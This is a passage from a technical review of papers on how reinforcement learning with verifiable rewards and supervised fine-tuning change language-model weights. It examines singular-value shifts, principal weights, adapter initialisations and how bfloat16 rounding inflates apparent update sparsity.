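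Even a small amount of shrinkage can dominate κ_spec when the rest of the update is random. For example, if a 1,536×1,536 matrix is shrunk by 1% and a random update with 4% of its norm is added, the shrinkage contributes only a seventeenth of the total update's squared norm, yet κ_spec is about 91. That is within the range that *ISO* reports for SFT on the 1.5B model.

The O matrices of the 14B model come close to the extreme case. The highest possible κ_spec for these matrices is 5,120, their larger dimension, and SFT produced a mean of 4,810, so about 94% of the update's squared norm went into changing singular values. Multiplying O by a single factor would produce almost the same κ_spec, and the NSS of up to 40% suggests that the factor could be far from 1. But an update that raised some singular values and lowered others, with the directions fixed, would have an equally high κ_spec, so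 this measurement can't confirm that SFT multiplied O by a single factor.

Weight decay is one possible source of uniform shrinkage. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, can apply it by multiplying every weight by a number just below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, decay alone would shrink a matrix by about 1%. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a coefficient of 0.01 and 3,000 steps, the shrinkage would be about 0.003%. These settings are illustrative, and gradients can oppose the decay, but they show how a difference in optimizer settings could look like a difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Decay at such settings would not explain a 40% change in O.

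Rescaling can't fully explain how SFT changes the 1.5B model either, because a rescaled matrix keeps all its singular vectors, and the plots in *ISO* show many rank-matched vectors turning by nearly 90° under SFT. A direct test, which needs only the two checkpoints, would be to find the multiple of W₀ closest to W₊, subtract it from W₊, and compute κ_spec for the remainder. If the result fell to about 1, uniform rescaling would account for the contrast with RLVR. If it stayed in the hundreds, SFT would be changing the relative sizes of the singular values.

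Two different changes to a matrix can produce the same NSS, and how one should read the SFT results depends on which one occurred. Multiplying a matrix by 0.99 shortens its output by 1% without changing the output's direction, whereas amplifying some directions and suppressing others changes what the matrix passes on.

### What else differs between the runs

The two 14B comparisons control for the starting point, and the Qwen3-14B pair also controls for maths performance. The models in every comparison still differ in other ways.

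In their own RLVR runs for *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. SFT at a higher rate would usually change the weights more over the same number of steps, whatever the loss. The number of steps and the amount of training data also affect the size of the change. The two 14B checkpoints compared in *ISO* also differ in their training data, objectives and optimization procedures, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

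The data differ in content as well as quantity. A stronger model's outputs may be in a style that the student would rarely use. Learning that style may require a large update. If so, SFT on text closer to the student's own might affect the spectrum much as RLVR does.

κ_spec removes the direct effect of update size, but not these differences. It can show that a particular SFT run put more of its movement into the singular values than a particular RLVR run did. To attribute this to the SFT loss itself, one would need runs that share their starting point, data and optimizer settings as far as the two methods allow.

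### SFT runs that preserved the spectrum

In other experiments, SFT left the singular values almost unchanged too. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. They used SFT first, then reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, like GRPO, clips its objective to limit each policy update.

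The singular values of the query, key and value matrices hardly changed in either stage. In the first attention layer of Llama, the changes reached only about 0.005, and Jin and colleagues describe them as noise centred on zero. They report the same stability across all their experiments. The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains to-do notes. In the results section, Jin and colleagues write that the small changes are spread throughout the spectrum, but in the conclusion they write that the changes occur mainly at its two ends.

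The models' behaviour still changed considerably. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Llama's accuracy on the second test peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end of that stage. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4%. A comparison of singular values before and after SFT would have shown almost no change, despite the drop in accuracy.

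Jin and colleagues attribute these changes to rotations of the singular vectors. To test this, they replaced the SFT model's singular vectors with the original model's and left the SFT model's singular values unchanged. Restoring the vectors for the top 20% of singular values, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the new rules. They also put the SFT model's singular vectors into the model after reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

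These interventions show less about rotation than they seem to. If the singular values have hardly changed, a matrix with the old singular vectors and the new singular values is almost identical to the old matrix. Restoring every vector therefore undoes nearly all of the matrix's training, and restoring the top 20% undoes part of it, so we should expect either to bring back some of the old behaviour. The experiments do confirm that the changes in performance didn't depend on the small changes in the singular values.

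The rotation measurements have a more serious problem. For the first layer's MLP "up" matrix, Jin and colleagues report principal angles that rise smoothly from 25–30° to about 90°. The curves for SFT and reinforcement learning overlap, which Jin and colleagues interpret as evidence that both kinds of training rotate the weights in almost the same way.

But unrelated matrices of this size would give the same curve, because Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors instead of a top-k subset. In Llama, the up matrix maps 4,096 coordinates to 14,336. Its input singular vectors span the whole 4,096-dimensional space before and after training, so the principal angles on the input side must be zero. Its output singular vectors span a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space, and the angles between two random subspaces with these dimensions run from about 25° to about 90°.

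A real rotation of this size would also require a very large update. If even the smallest angle is 25°, every output of the new matrix lies at least 25° away from the subspace that contained all the old outputs, so the update's Frobenius norm must be at least 42% of the new matrix's. That is hard to reconcile with SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. An error in the calculation, such as comparing vectors that don't correspond, seems more likely, though only recomputing the angles from the checkpoints could confirm this. Until then, the overlapping curves are weak evidence that SFT and reinforcement learning rotate the weights equally. They also can't be compared with the top-k angles in *The Path Not Taken*, which measure something else.

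*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, a later paper with the same lead author, extends the behavioural experiments to a navigation task and to problems about the rank and determinant of matrices. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) again report that the singular values stay essentially constant in both stages, and that the loss and recovery of performance correlate with rotations of the singular vectors. This supports the earlier result but is not an independent replication.

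### Why the SFT results disagree

All four papers agree about reinforcement learning: it leaves the singular values nearly where they were. They disagree only about SFT.

Training scale could explain much of this difference. Jin and colleagues ran SFT on a single card game with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same rate Zhu and colleagues used in their own RLVR runs. The SFT checkpoints in *ISO* come from distillation, which changed the weights by at least several percent of their norm. A stable spectrum after a small SFT run therefore doesn't contradict a contracted one after a much larger run.

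The papers also use different measures. Jin and colleagues report absolute changes in singular values. A change of 0.005 is 0.05% of a singular value of 10, but 5% of a singular value of 0.1. More importantly, the absolute change doesn't measure what share of the update went into the spectrum. If SFT had shrunk a matrix by 0.01%, its singular values would look unchanged on any ordinary plot, but κ_spec would be at its maximum.

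They describe the changes as noise centred on zero, which hints at something closer to an isotropic update than to uniform shrinkage. Uniform shrinkage would lower every singular value, with the largest falling the most. Noise around zero would also fit a κ_spec much nearer 1 than the values in *ISO*. The model could matter too, since both SFT stages in *ISO* started from Qwen2.5 models, while the published plots of singular values from the card game are for Llama.

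Computing κ_spec for the card-game checkpoints would help to separate these explanations. A value near 1 after SFT would suggest that the high values in *ISO* come from large-scale distillation or its optimizer settings rather than from SFT itself. A value in the hundreds would mean that even gentle SFT moves the singular values more than expected by chance, and that the card-game updates were too small for the effect to show.

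## Why updates might avoid the principal directions

The measurements so far suggest that RLVR changes the singular values about as much as a random update of the same size would, but they don't show whether it avoids the principal directions. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues argue that it does, and offer the Three-Gate Theory as an explanation. According to the theory, a limit on KL divergence keeps each training step small, the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the step away from the principal directions, and the limited precision of stored weights hides the smallest changes. They give proofs for the KL limit and support the claim about steering with experiments.

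### How a KL limit bounds the weights

The theory starts from an objective that adds up reward and subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference policy q. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

q̃(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where R is the reward. Zhu and colleagues model a training step as fitting the policy to this target. They prove that if the target is already close to the current policy, the step's KL divergence is at most about equal to the target's KL divergence from the current policy.

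How close the target is depends on β. Suppose the reference is the current policy, which answers a question correctly 25% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With β = 10, the target answers correctly 29% of the time and its KL divergence from the current policy is 0.004. With β = 1, the figures are 71% and 0.47, which is no longer a small step. As β approaches zero, the target's probability of answering correctly approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 4, about 1.39. We can therefore conclude little from the result about runs with a weak penalty or none.

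The next step in the proof turns a KL limit into a limit on the weights. For a small change Δ in the parameters,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. If F is at least μ in every direction the update can take, a step with a KL divergence of at most K satisfies ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ), up to a small correction. The same limit applies to the Frobenius norm of any single matrix's update, since ΔW is part of Δ.

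For example, take a two-parameter model with F = diag(100, 1) and K = 0.005. Training can move the first parameter by 0.01 or the second by 0.1 before it reaches the KL limit. The bound uses the smaller value of F, so it allows a change of 0.1 in either parameter.

In a transformer, F is exactly zero in some directions. For example, rotating the output of the value matrix V within an attention head and cancelling the rotation in O leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A KL limit doesn't restrict such changes. Zhu and colleagues exclude them by assuming a positive μ on the directions that the update uses, but they don't estimate μ, so the bound gives no number for any actual model.

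The optimizer limits the size of each update more directly. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that Zhu and colleagues used, one update to a 1,536×1,536 matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most roughly 0.0015. This limit doesn't depend on the training objective, so it would also apply to SFT with the same optimizer settings.

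### Clipping without a KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, but they argue that clipping also limits the KL divergence. Suppose that every token's probability after the step, divided by its probability before, stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Each token then adds at most −log(1 − ε) to the KL divergence, or 0.22 for ε = 0.2. For small steps the bound tightens to about ε²/2, or 0.02 per token. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, even the tighter bound allows a KL divergence of 20, so it is far too loose to explain small updates.

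Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in this range. A clipped token stops contributing to the gradient, but updates from other tokens can still push its ratio further out, because all tokens share the same parameters. On the first gradient update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Zhu and colleagues made four gradient updates per batch of samples, so clipping could act only on the last three.

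Even a tight limit on each step could allow a large change over a whole run. Over 3,000 steps, the weights could move 3,000 times as far as in one step if every step pointed the same way, or about 55 times as far if the directions were random. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it could grow by a factor of 9 million in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence per token rose steadily in a DAPO run without a penalty. This shows only that each step was small, though they take it as a sign of constraint. The evidence that RLVR finishes close to its starting policy comes from experiments, such as those by Shenfeld and colleagues, not from the one-step bound.

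### From a limited size to a direction

Zhu and colleagues bound the update's size, then use Wedin's and Weyl's bounds to conclude that the singular values and principal directions can't move far. This is correct, but it applies to every update of that size, including one that lies entirely along the top singular direction. The proofs therefore don't show that an update is more likely to lie in one direction than another.

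The steering claim is that a pretrained model has some high-curvature directions, in which small changes to the weights alter its behaviour sharply, and that a KL-limited step tends to avoid them. The two-parameter example makes this look plausible, because the same KL limit allows a longer step in the flatter direction. But training moves the weights where the gradient points. The policy gradient along a direction v of length one is the average of A · (v·∇log π), where A is the advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed

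√(E[A²] · vᵀFv)

In the example, with E[A²] = 1, the gradient can be as large as 10 along the first parameter but at most 1 along the second. So the reward can produce a large gradient only in directions that change the outputs substantially, which is the opposite of what the steering claim requires. AdamW partly evens out the difference by rescaling each entry separately, but it does not inherently favor flat directions.

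The theory also requires the high-curvature directions to coincide with the principal directions, which a matrix's singular values alone can't establish. When W changes by ΔW, its output for an input x changes by ΔWx, which doesn't depend on W's singular values. The curvature depends on which inputs the matrix receives and how later layers use its output. Trained matrices may well receive inputs that lie mostly along their principal input directions, but this has to be measured.

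Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a proxy for curvature, because measuring curvature directly would take too much compute for models that write long chains of reasoning.

### Principal weights and the overlap test

*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang et al., 2025) introduced principal weights as a way to choose which parameters to train during SFT. The method computes the SVD of a weight matrix, keeps only the k largest singular values and their directions, and multiplies these back together. The principal weights are the entries with the largest absolute values in this low-rank reconstruction. Training only the top 5% of them gave better results on reasoning tasks than training every weight.

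To test whether the principal weights matter more than others, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.01 to different sets of weights in Llama-2-7B. Noise in the principal weights made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also stopped completing "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain", and the accuracy of a version fine-tuned for arithmetic fell to zero. Noise in weights chosen by other criteria had little effect.

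For small noise around a minimum of the loss, the average damage is proportional to the average curvature over the chosen weights, so this supports the proxy to some extent. However, noise that destroys a model's accuracy isn't small. Part of the damage may also come from how the noise is arranged. Liu and colleagues found that noise in the principal weights raised a matrix's operator norm far more than noise of similar Frobenius norm elsewhere, even in random matrices. The large entries of a low-rank reconstruction tend to fall in the same few rows and columns, and noise concentrated there can combine into a large change in one direction.

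Principal weights are also different from principal directions, and an update can leave every principal weight unchanged while still rotating the principal directions. For diag(10, 1) and k = 1, the reconstruction has a single non-zero entry, the 10, which is the only principal weight. In the earlier example, the off-diagonal update didn't change this entry but still rotated the top singular vector, while adding 0.1 to the entry caused no rotation.

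For the overlap test, Zhu and colleagues marked three sets of entries in each matrix: those that changed during RLVR, the principal weights, and the entries of W₀ with the smallest absolute values. They computed the share of changed entries that were principal weights. If changes fell at random, this share would equal the principal weights' share of all entries. The measured share was lower across layers, while the share of changes in low-magnitude entries was above chance. After they removed principal weights that also had a low magnitude in W₀, the overlap between changed entries and principal weights fell much further.

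The paper contrasts this with SFT, which it describes as targeting principal weights. The overlap test can hardly show such targeting. In the SFT stage for Qwen3-8B, 99.4% of the weights changed, so if half the entries are principal weights, between 49.7% and 50.3% of the changes must fall on them. Liu and colleagues deliberately restricted SFT to the principal weights, so their results don't show that ordinary SFT targets them either. In the O, up and down matrices, the restricted SFT rotated the top singular directions more than ordinary SFT did.

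### How much rounding could explain

The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of an entry. A change of 0.00005 therefore shows up in an entry of 0.01 but disappears in an entry of 0.1. Principal weights tend to be large, so updates could appear to avoid them even if the changes were made without regard to which weights are principal.

In the long RLVR run on the 1.5B model, the update was roughly 0.4% as large as the weights. If the weights and the update both have independent Gaussian entries, and the typical rounding threshold is 0.29% of a weight's size, rounding would hide the change in about 40% of entries. This is close to the 36% and 38% of unchanged weights that Zhu and colleagues report for two long runs on this model. A weight half the typical size would visibly change about 70% of the time, and one twice the typical size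 only about 14% of the time.

The masks from Zhu and colleagues' training experiments on the same model show how closely principal weights and magnitude are linked. From the sizes of the masks, 48% of the principal weights are also in the low-magnitude set, compared with 69% of the other weights. Combining these figures with the Gaussian estimate gives the overlap that rounding alone would produce:

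| Set of entries | Share of all entries | Share of visible changes from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Principal weights | 50% | about 46% |
| Low-magnitude weights | 59% | about 76% |
| Principal weights that aren't low-magnitude | 26% | about 15% |

Rounding alone reproduces all three patterns: a shortfall on principal weights, an excess on small ones, and a larger shortfall after removing the small principal weights. The estimate is rough, and the real overlap with principal weights may be lower than 46%. If so, the rest of the shortfall would need another explanation.

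Zhu and colleagues reply that precision can't be the whole cause, because their training software keeps the optimizer's state and accumulates gradients at higher precision. Many tiny steps can therefore add up instead of each being rounded away. But the total change still has to exceed a threshold to appear in the stored weights, and that threshold is higher for larger entries. A better test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same magnitude, or measure the size of each change at full precision instead of counting which entries changed.

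### Rotating and permuting attention heads

Separate RLVR runs from the same model tend to change the same weight entries, even with different data and algorithms. The changed entries form stripes along the rows of Q, K and V and the columns of O. Zhu and colleagues attributed this pattern to the geometry of the pretrained weights, and tested this by altering two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training.

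Before RLVR, Zhu and colleagues altered the weights in two layers of the model without changing its outputs. In layers 20 and 25, they multiplied V by a rotation within each attention head and adjusted O to cancel it. In layer 20, they also shuffled the order of the heads, with matching changes to Q, K, V and O. They then compared the entries that RLVR changed in this model with those it changed in the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in layers 20 and 25 but stayed high in all the other layers.

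This is good evidence that where the changes occur depends on the particular weights, not just on the architecture. It is much weaker evidence that updates avoid principal directions, because the alterations preserve the singular values of every matrix they modify and leave the curvature unchanged, apart from moving it to new coordinates.

Shuffling the heads only relabels them. Even if RLVR made the same changes to the same heads as before, those changes would sit in different rows and columns, so comparing the updates position by position would show low overlap. Testing whether the updates followed the heads would require restoring the original head order before comparing. Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

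Rounding could also produce the result, because small entries change more easily than large ones. If two unrelated Gaussian updates to the same matrix each change half its entries after rounding, two thirds of the entries changed by one will also be changed by the other, instead of the half expected by chance. A rotation moves the small entries, so this overlap would disappear only in the rotated layers. But rounding doesn't explain why the changes form stripes unless the small entries also form stripes.

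### Training only some of the weights

If RLVR naturally updates weights other than the principal ones, freezing the principal weights should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different fixed sets of weights and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracies they report.

| Weights trained | Share of parameters | 320 steps | 500 steps |
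|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Low-magnitude only | 59% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random | 74% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

Some of the 500-step averages are up to 0.2 points lower than the mean of the four benchmark scores in the same row, but this doesn't change the ranking.

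Training only the principal weights gave the worst result at both measurements, 3.6 points below full training at the first and 3.2 at the second. Training only the other half of the weights, which is the fairest comparison, gave results 1.6 and 1.5 points higher than training the principal weights. The 74% mask beat a random mask of the same size by 0.9 and 1.5 points.

These gaps are small for such tests. Two of the benchmarks have 30 questions and one has 40. Zhu and colleagues averaged over many sampled answers, but sampling alone could still give the difference between two averages a standard error of up to about 0.8 points. Differences between training runs would add more variation, and they report no repeated runs. At 500 steps, nearly all of the 74% mask's advantage over the random one comes from AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam, where it scored 40.3% against 34.7%. On the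 other three benchmarks the two masks were within 0.4 points of each other. I would treat the difference from full training as real and the difference from the random mask as suggestive.

The KL curves are harder to reconcile with the theory. When only the principal weights were trainable, the policy's KL divergence from the base model rose most slowly. If these weights had especially high curvature, changes of a given size should have altered the outputs more, and the KL divergence should have risen faster. Rounding could also explain this simply. Training software typically runs the model with a rounded copy of the weights. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an entry of 0.05 needs about 120 updates in the same direction before its rounded value changes, so a run restricted to large entries would start slowly. Training only the low-magnitude weights gave the second-best result at 320 steps, behind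 full training, which also fits this explanation.

### Adapters that start from principal components

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to control the direction of an update. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has a low rank r and is added to W₀. In standard LoRA, A starts with random values and B with zeros. PiSSA instead starts BA as the r largest singular components of W₀ and freezes the rest. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) explains that MiLoRA starts from the smallest components, so its frozen part keeps the principal ones.

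Early in PiSSA training, every change to B acts on the top-r input directions, and every change to A acts on the top-r output directions. Almost the whole update therefore rotates the principal directions or changes their singular values. If RLVR works only when updates avoid the principal directions, PiSSA should do badly.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA for 200 steps. They tested three ranks and three learning rates on the 1.5B model, and three learning rates on Llama-3.2-3B. PiSSA gave no clear gain in accuracy, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early, while LoRA remained more stable.

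The collapse may result from the size of the updates as well as their direction. PiSSA's starting matrices contain the square roots of the largest singular values, so the same change to B alters W much more than it would in standard LoRA. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) includes a theorem on this amplification and links the collapse of both PiSSA and MiLoRA to large gradients and rapid growth in KL divergence. Gradually lowering the learning rate made MiLoRA almost as stable as LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training. Update size seems to explain much of MiLoRA's collapse, while the direction of PiSSA's updates may be a separate problem.

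### Where MiLoRA's updates end up

The steering claim also implies that MiLoRA should suit RLVR, because it starts away from the principal directions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, using the same 1.5B model with rank 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 1,024 steps. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.5%, full training 44.9% and LoRA 42.5%. PiSSA fell to 0.2%, as the theory predicts, but MiLoRA also fell, to 18.0%.

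MiLoRA's reward rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, its update peaked sharply at the top singular directions, much like PiSSA's. Yin and colleagues say that MiLoRA's starting matrices are so small that they barely constrain training, and that the gradient aligns with the principal directions and so pulls the update back towards them.

That explanation conflicts with the steering claim, which Yin and colleagues themselves use to explain PiSSA's failure. If the pretrained geometry steered RLVR away from the principal directions, an adapter that started away from them should have stayed away. The claim also fits poorly with their measurements of full training, where the update was spread evenly across the singular directions, with no dip at the principal ones, roughly as a random update would be.

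One weakness in Yin and colleagues' account of MiLoRA is that standard LoRA also starts with a product BA of zero and faces the same gradient, yet it trained without trouble. The peak could also be a result of the collapse instead of its cause, because they measured the update after the model had already failed.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found no such drift in *GeoRA*, where they trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rank-16 adapters. MiLoRA's update stayed mostly in the directions with small singular values. Neither PiSSA nor MiLoRA collapsed. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, PiSSA beat LoRA by about 0.9 points on Qwen and 1.8 on Llama, and MiLoRA beat LoRA by about 0.5 and 0.8. PiSSA did collapse on Qwen3-4B when they raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵.

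PiSSA's updates can stay in the principal directions and still raise accuracy, at least at a moderate learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report an NSS of about 40% for PiSSA and over 20% for LoRA, compared with about 0.01% for the long full-parameter run in *ISO*. If these figures are right, RLVR doesn't need to preserve the spectrum to improve a model's mathematics. I would want an independent check first, because an NSS of 20% requires an update at least a fifth as large as the original matrix. Oddly, for three benchmarks outside mathematics, the results table also lists exactly the same scores for each model before and after full training.

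Adapter experiments also raise doubts about the Three-Gate Theory's emphasis on RLVR learning from the model's own samples. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO with intermediate methods on grade-school mathematics problems, and attributes most of the spectral differences to baseline subtraction. This step subtracts an average reward, which gives below-average answers a negative weight. The source of the answers and whether they were sampled during training mattered less. At small learning rates, GRPO also rotated the singular directions of the adapter BA faster than SFT did, but this doesn't show how far the principal directions of W turned.

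A more direct test would use full-parameter runs and measure, at full precision, the share of ΔW that connects the top input directions to the top output directions. If that share were well below the share expected from a random update, neither rounding nor the size of the update could explain the shortfall. *The Path Not Taken* doesn't report this share.

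## Why few changed parameters is a different property from a preserved spectrum

The finding that reinforcement learning leaves most parameters unchanged is older and better known than the one about singular values. Neither finding necessarily supports the other, because the number of unchanged parameters depends heavily on the number format in which a checkpoint stores its weights.

### How the estimates developed

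*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It reported that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, whichever of seven algorithms the developers used, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values in the storage format are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the test can miss real changes. When they lowered the tolerance to 10⁻⁸, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but hardly changed for a third.

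In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues used a relative test instead. It counts a weight as unchanged if the old and new values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Two different numbers in this format always differ by more than 0.39%, so the test amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical. Four of their results come from two models for which both kinds of training are available:

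| Starting checkpoint | Training | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | RLVR | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3% |

The long runs on the 1.5B model are at the low end of the reported range for RLVR, in which 36–92% of parameters stay unchanged. More than 60% of the parameters changed in these runs, but the singular values drifted by only about 0.01%, so a preserved spectrum doesn't require a sparse update.

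### What bfloat16 rounds away

Most of these checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values differ by 0.39% to 0.78% of the number itself.

In bfloat16, a weight of about 0.025 is stored as 0.025024, and the next value up is 0.025146. If training adds 0.000001, the result rounds back to 0.025024. The weight has to move more than half the gap, about 0.00006, before its stored value changes.

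The threshold grows with the weight. The last column of the table shows roughly how many updates of 10⁻⁶, all in the same direction, a weight needs before its stored value changes:

| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Smallest visible change | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.025 | 0.00012 | 0.000061 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 490 |

Training software usually keeps a "master" copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format whose gaps between adjacent values are 65,536 times narrower than bfloat16's. The small updates add up in this copy, and the bfloat16 value changes once their total crosses the rounding threshold.

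This rounding is the last gate of the Three-Gate Theory, according to which it makes a preference for certain weights look like sparsity.

### How much of the sparsity comes from storage

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, which makes each update larger. The apparent sparsity largely disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test by repeating the same training in float32. The model performed identically, and its update showed no sparsity.

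Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found non-zero gradients for about 99% of parameters at each step, although Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that about 70% of parameters remain untouched throughout training. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from three families with GRPO on mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. After conversion to bfloat16, about 99% of the weights were the same as one step earlier. Judging by the sizes of the weights alone, 95% to 98% would stay the same even if every update were as large as the optimizer allows.

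The number format also affects how many weights change. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) compares bfloat16 with float16, which has three more mantissa bits, so the gaps between representable values are an eighth as wide. After the first four optimizer steps on a 1.5B model, 1.16% of the weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21% in float16.

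Weight changes too small for bfloat16 to register can still add up to a large change in accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested a 1.7B model on 64 logic puzzles. When they ran the model in float32, a single optimizer step raised its accuracy from 17% to 84%. The bfloat16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. This is one small experiment, and such a large jump from a single step is startling.

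Mukherjee and colleagues favoured a different explanation for sparsity, which is that the model trains on text it is already likely to produce. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its parameters unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, because familiar text may lead to smaller updates, which rounding hides more often. Learning rates could also contribute, since reinforcement learning typically uses lower ones than SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 5×10⁻⁶. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public checkpoints and didn't match the sizes of the updates, so their comparisons can't separate these causes.

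They also retrained two models while freezing every weight that had not changed in the original run. Accuracy was at least as good, and all the final weights matched those of the original run to within 10⁻⁴. This match is weak evidence that the two runs made the same changes, because at their learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 updates in the same direction to move 10⁻⁴. Many weights in the model before reinforcement learning would probably pass the same test.

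### Whether runs change the same entries

Zhu and colleagues also point to the overlap between runs as a sign that precision alone can't explain the pattern. They compared five RLVR checkpoints that started from the same 1.5B model. For each pair, they measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of entries that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. In the 13th layer, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix. If each run had changed entries at random, the overlap would have been between 0.37 and 0.47.

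In the query matrix, about 73% of the entries changed by one run were also changed by another, compared with 60% by chance. The corresponding overlap values were 0.58 and 0.43.

However, all five runs started with the same weights, so the same small entries would change easily in each. With Gaussian weights and updates, as in the earlier estimates, rounding alone would give a Jaccard overlap of about 0.52 to 0.57 at the observed rates of change. This accounts for roughly 80% of the excess over chance, even if the runs don't tend to update the same places.

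The same calculation fits an earlier result from Mukherjee and colleagues. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the entries that one run changed were also changed by the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding alone would produce an overlap of about 63%.

The estimate is rough, and it doesn't account for the stripes that the changes form. In one run, the same rows of the query matrix had the most changes from step 240 to step 1,200. The stripes are better evidence of a preference than the overlap is. Comparing them with the average weight size in each row would show whether rounding could produce them too.

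### Two counterexamples

We could infer little about the spectrum from the number of changed parameters, even if rounding didn't affect the count. For example, changing the second diagonal entry of the 3×3 matrix diag(10, 1, 1) from 1 to 20 leaves eight of the nine entries the same, so the update is 89% sparse. But the singular values go from 10, 1 and 1 to 20, 10 and 1, and the top singular direction turns by 90°. The normalized spectral shift is 133%.

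Adding either 10⁻⁶ or −10⁻⁶ to each entry of a 4096×4096 matrix, with the signs chosen at random, changes every entry, so the update's sparsity is zero. But the update's operator norm is only about 2 × √4096 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.3×10⁻⁴, and by Weyl's inequality no singular value can move further than that.

If the matrix were stored in bfloat16 and its entries were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, this second update would change only the entries smaller in magnitude than about 0.0005. About 98% of the stored values would stay the same, so rounding alone would take the update from 0% sparse to about 98% sparse.

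The count also doesn't reflect how the changes combine. If every change were positive, the count would be the same, but the operator norm would be 0.0041, about 32 times as large.

A sparse update also doesn't have to be low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Scattered changes usually produce a matrix of nearly full rank, so this result is not very surprising. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) also shows that the measured rank depends on the cutoff below which a singular value counts as zero. For SFT on a 0.5B model, raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value lowered the measured rank from 97% to 79% of the maximum.

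### What happens when the coordinates change

The number of changed entries also depends on the coordinates used to write the matrix. If we rotate the first two coordinates of the 3×3 example by 45° on both the input and output sides, the upper-left 2×2 block has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) before the update, and (15, −5) and (−5, 15) after it. Four entries change instead of one, but the singular values are still 10, 1 and 1 before the update and 20, 10 and 1 after it.

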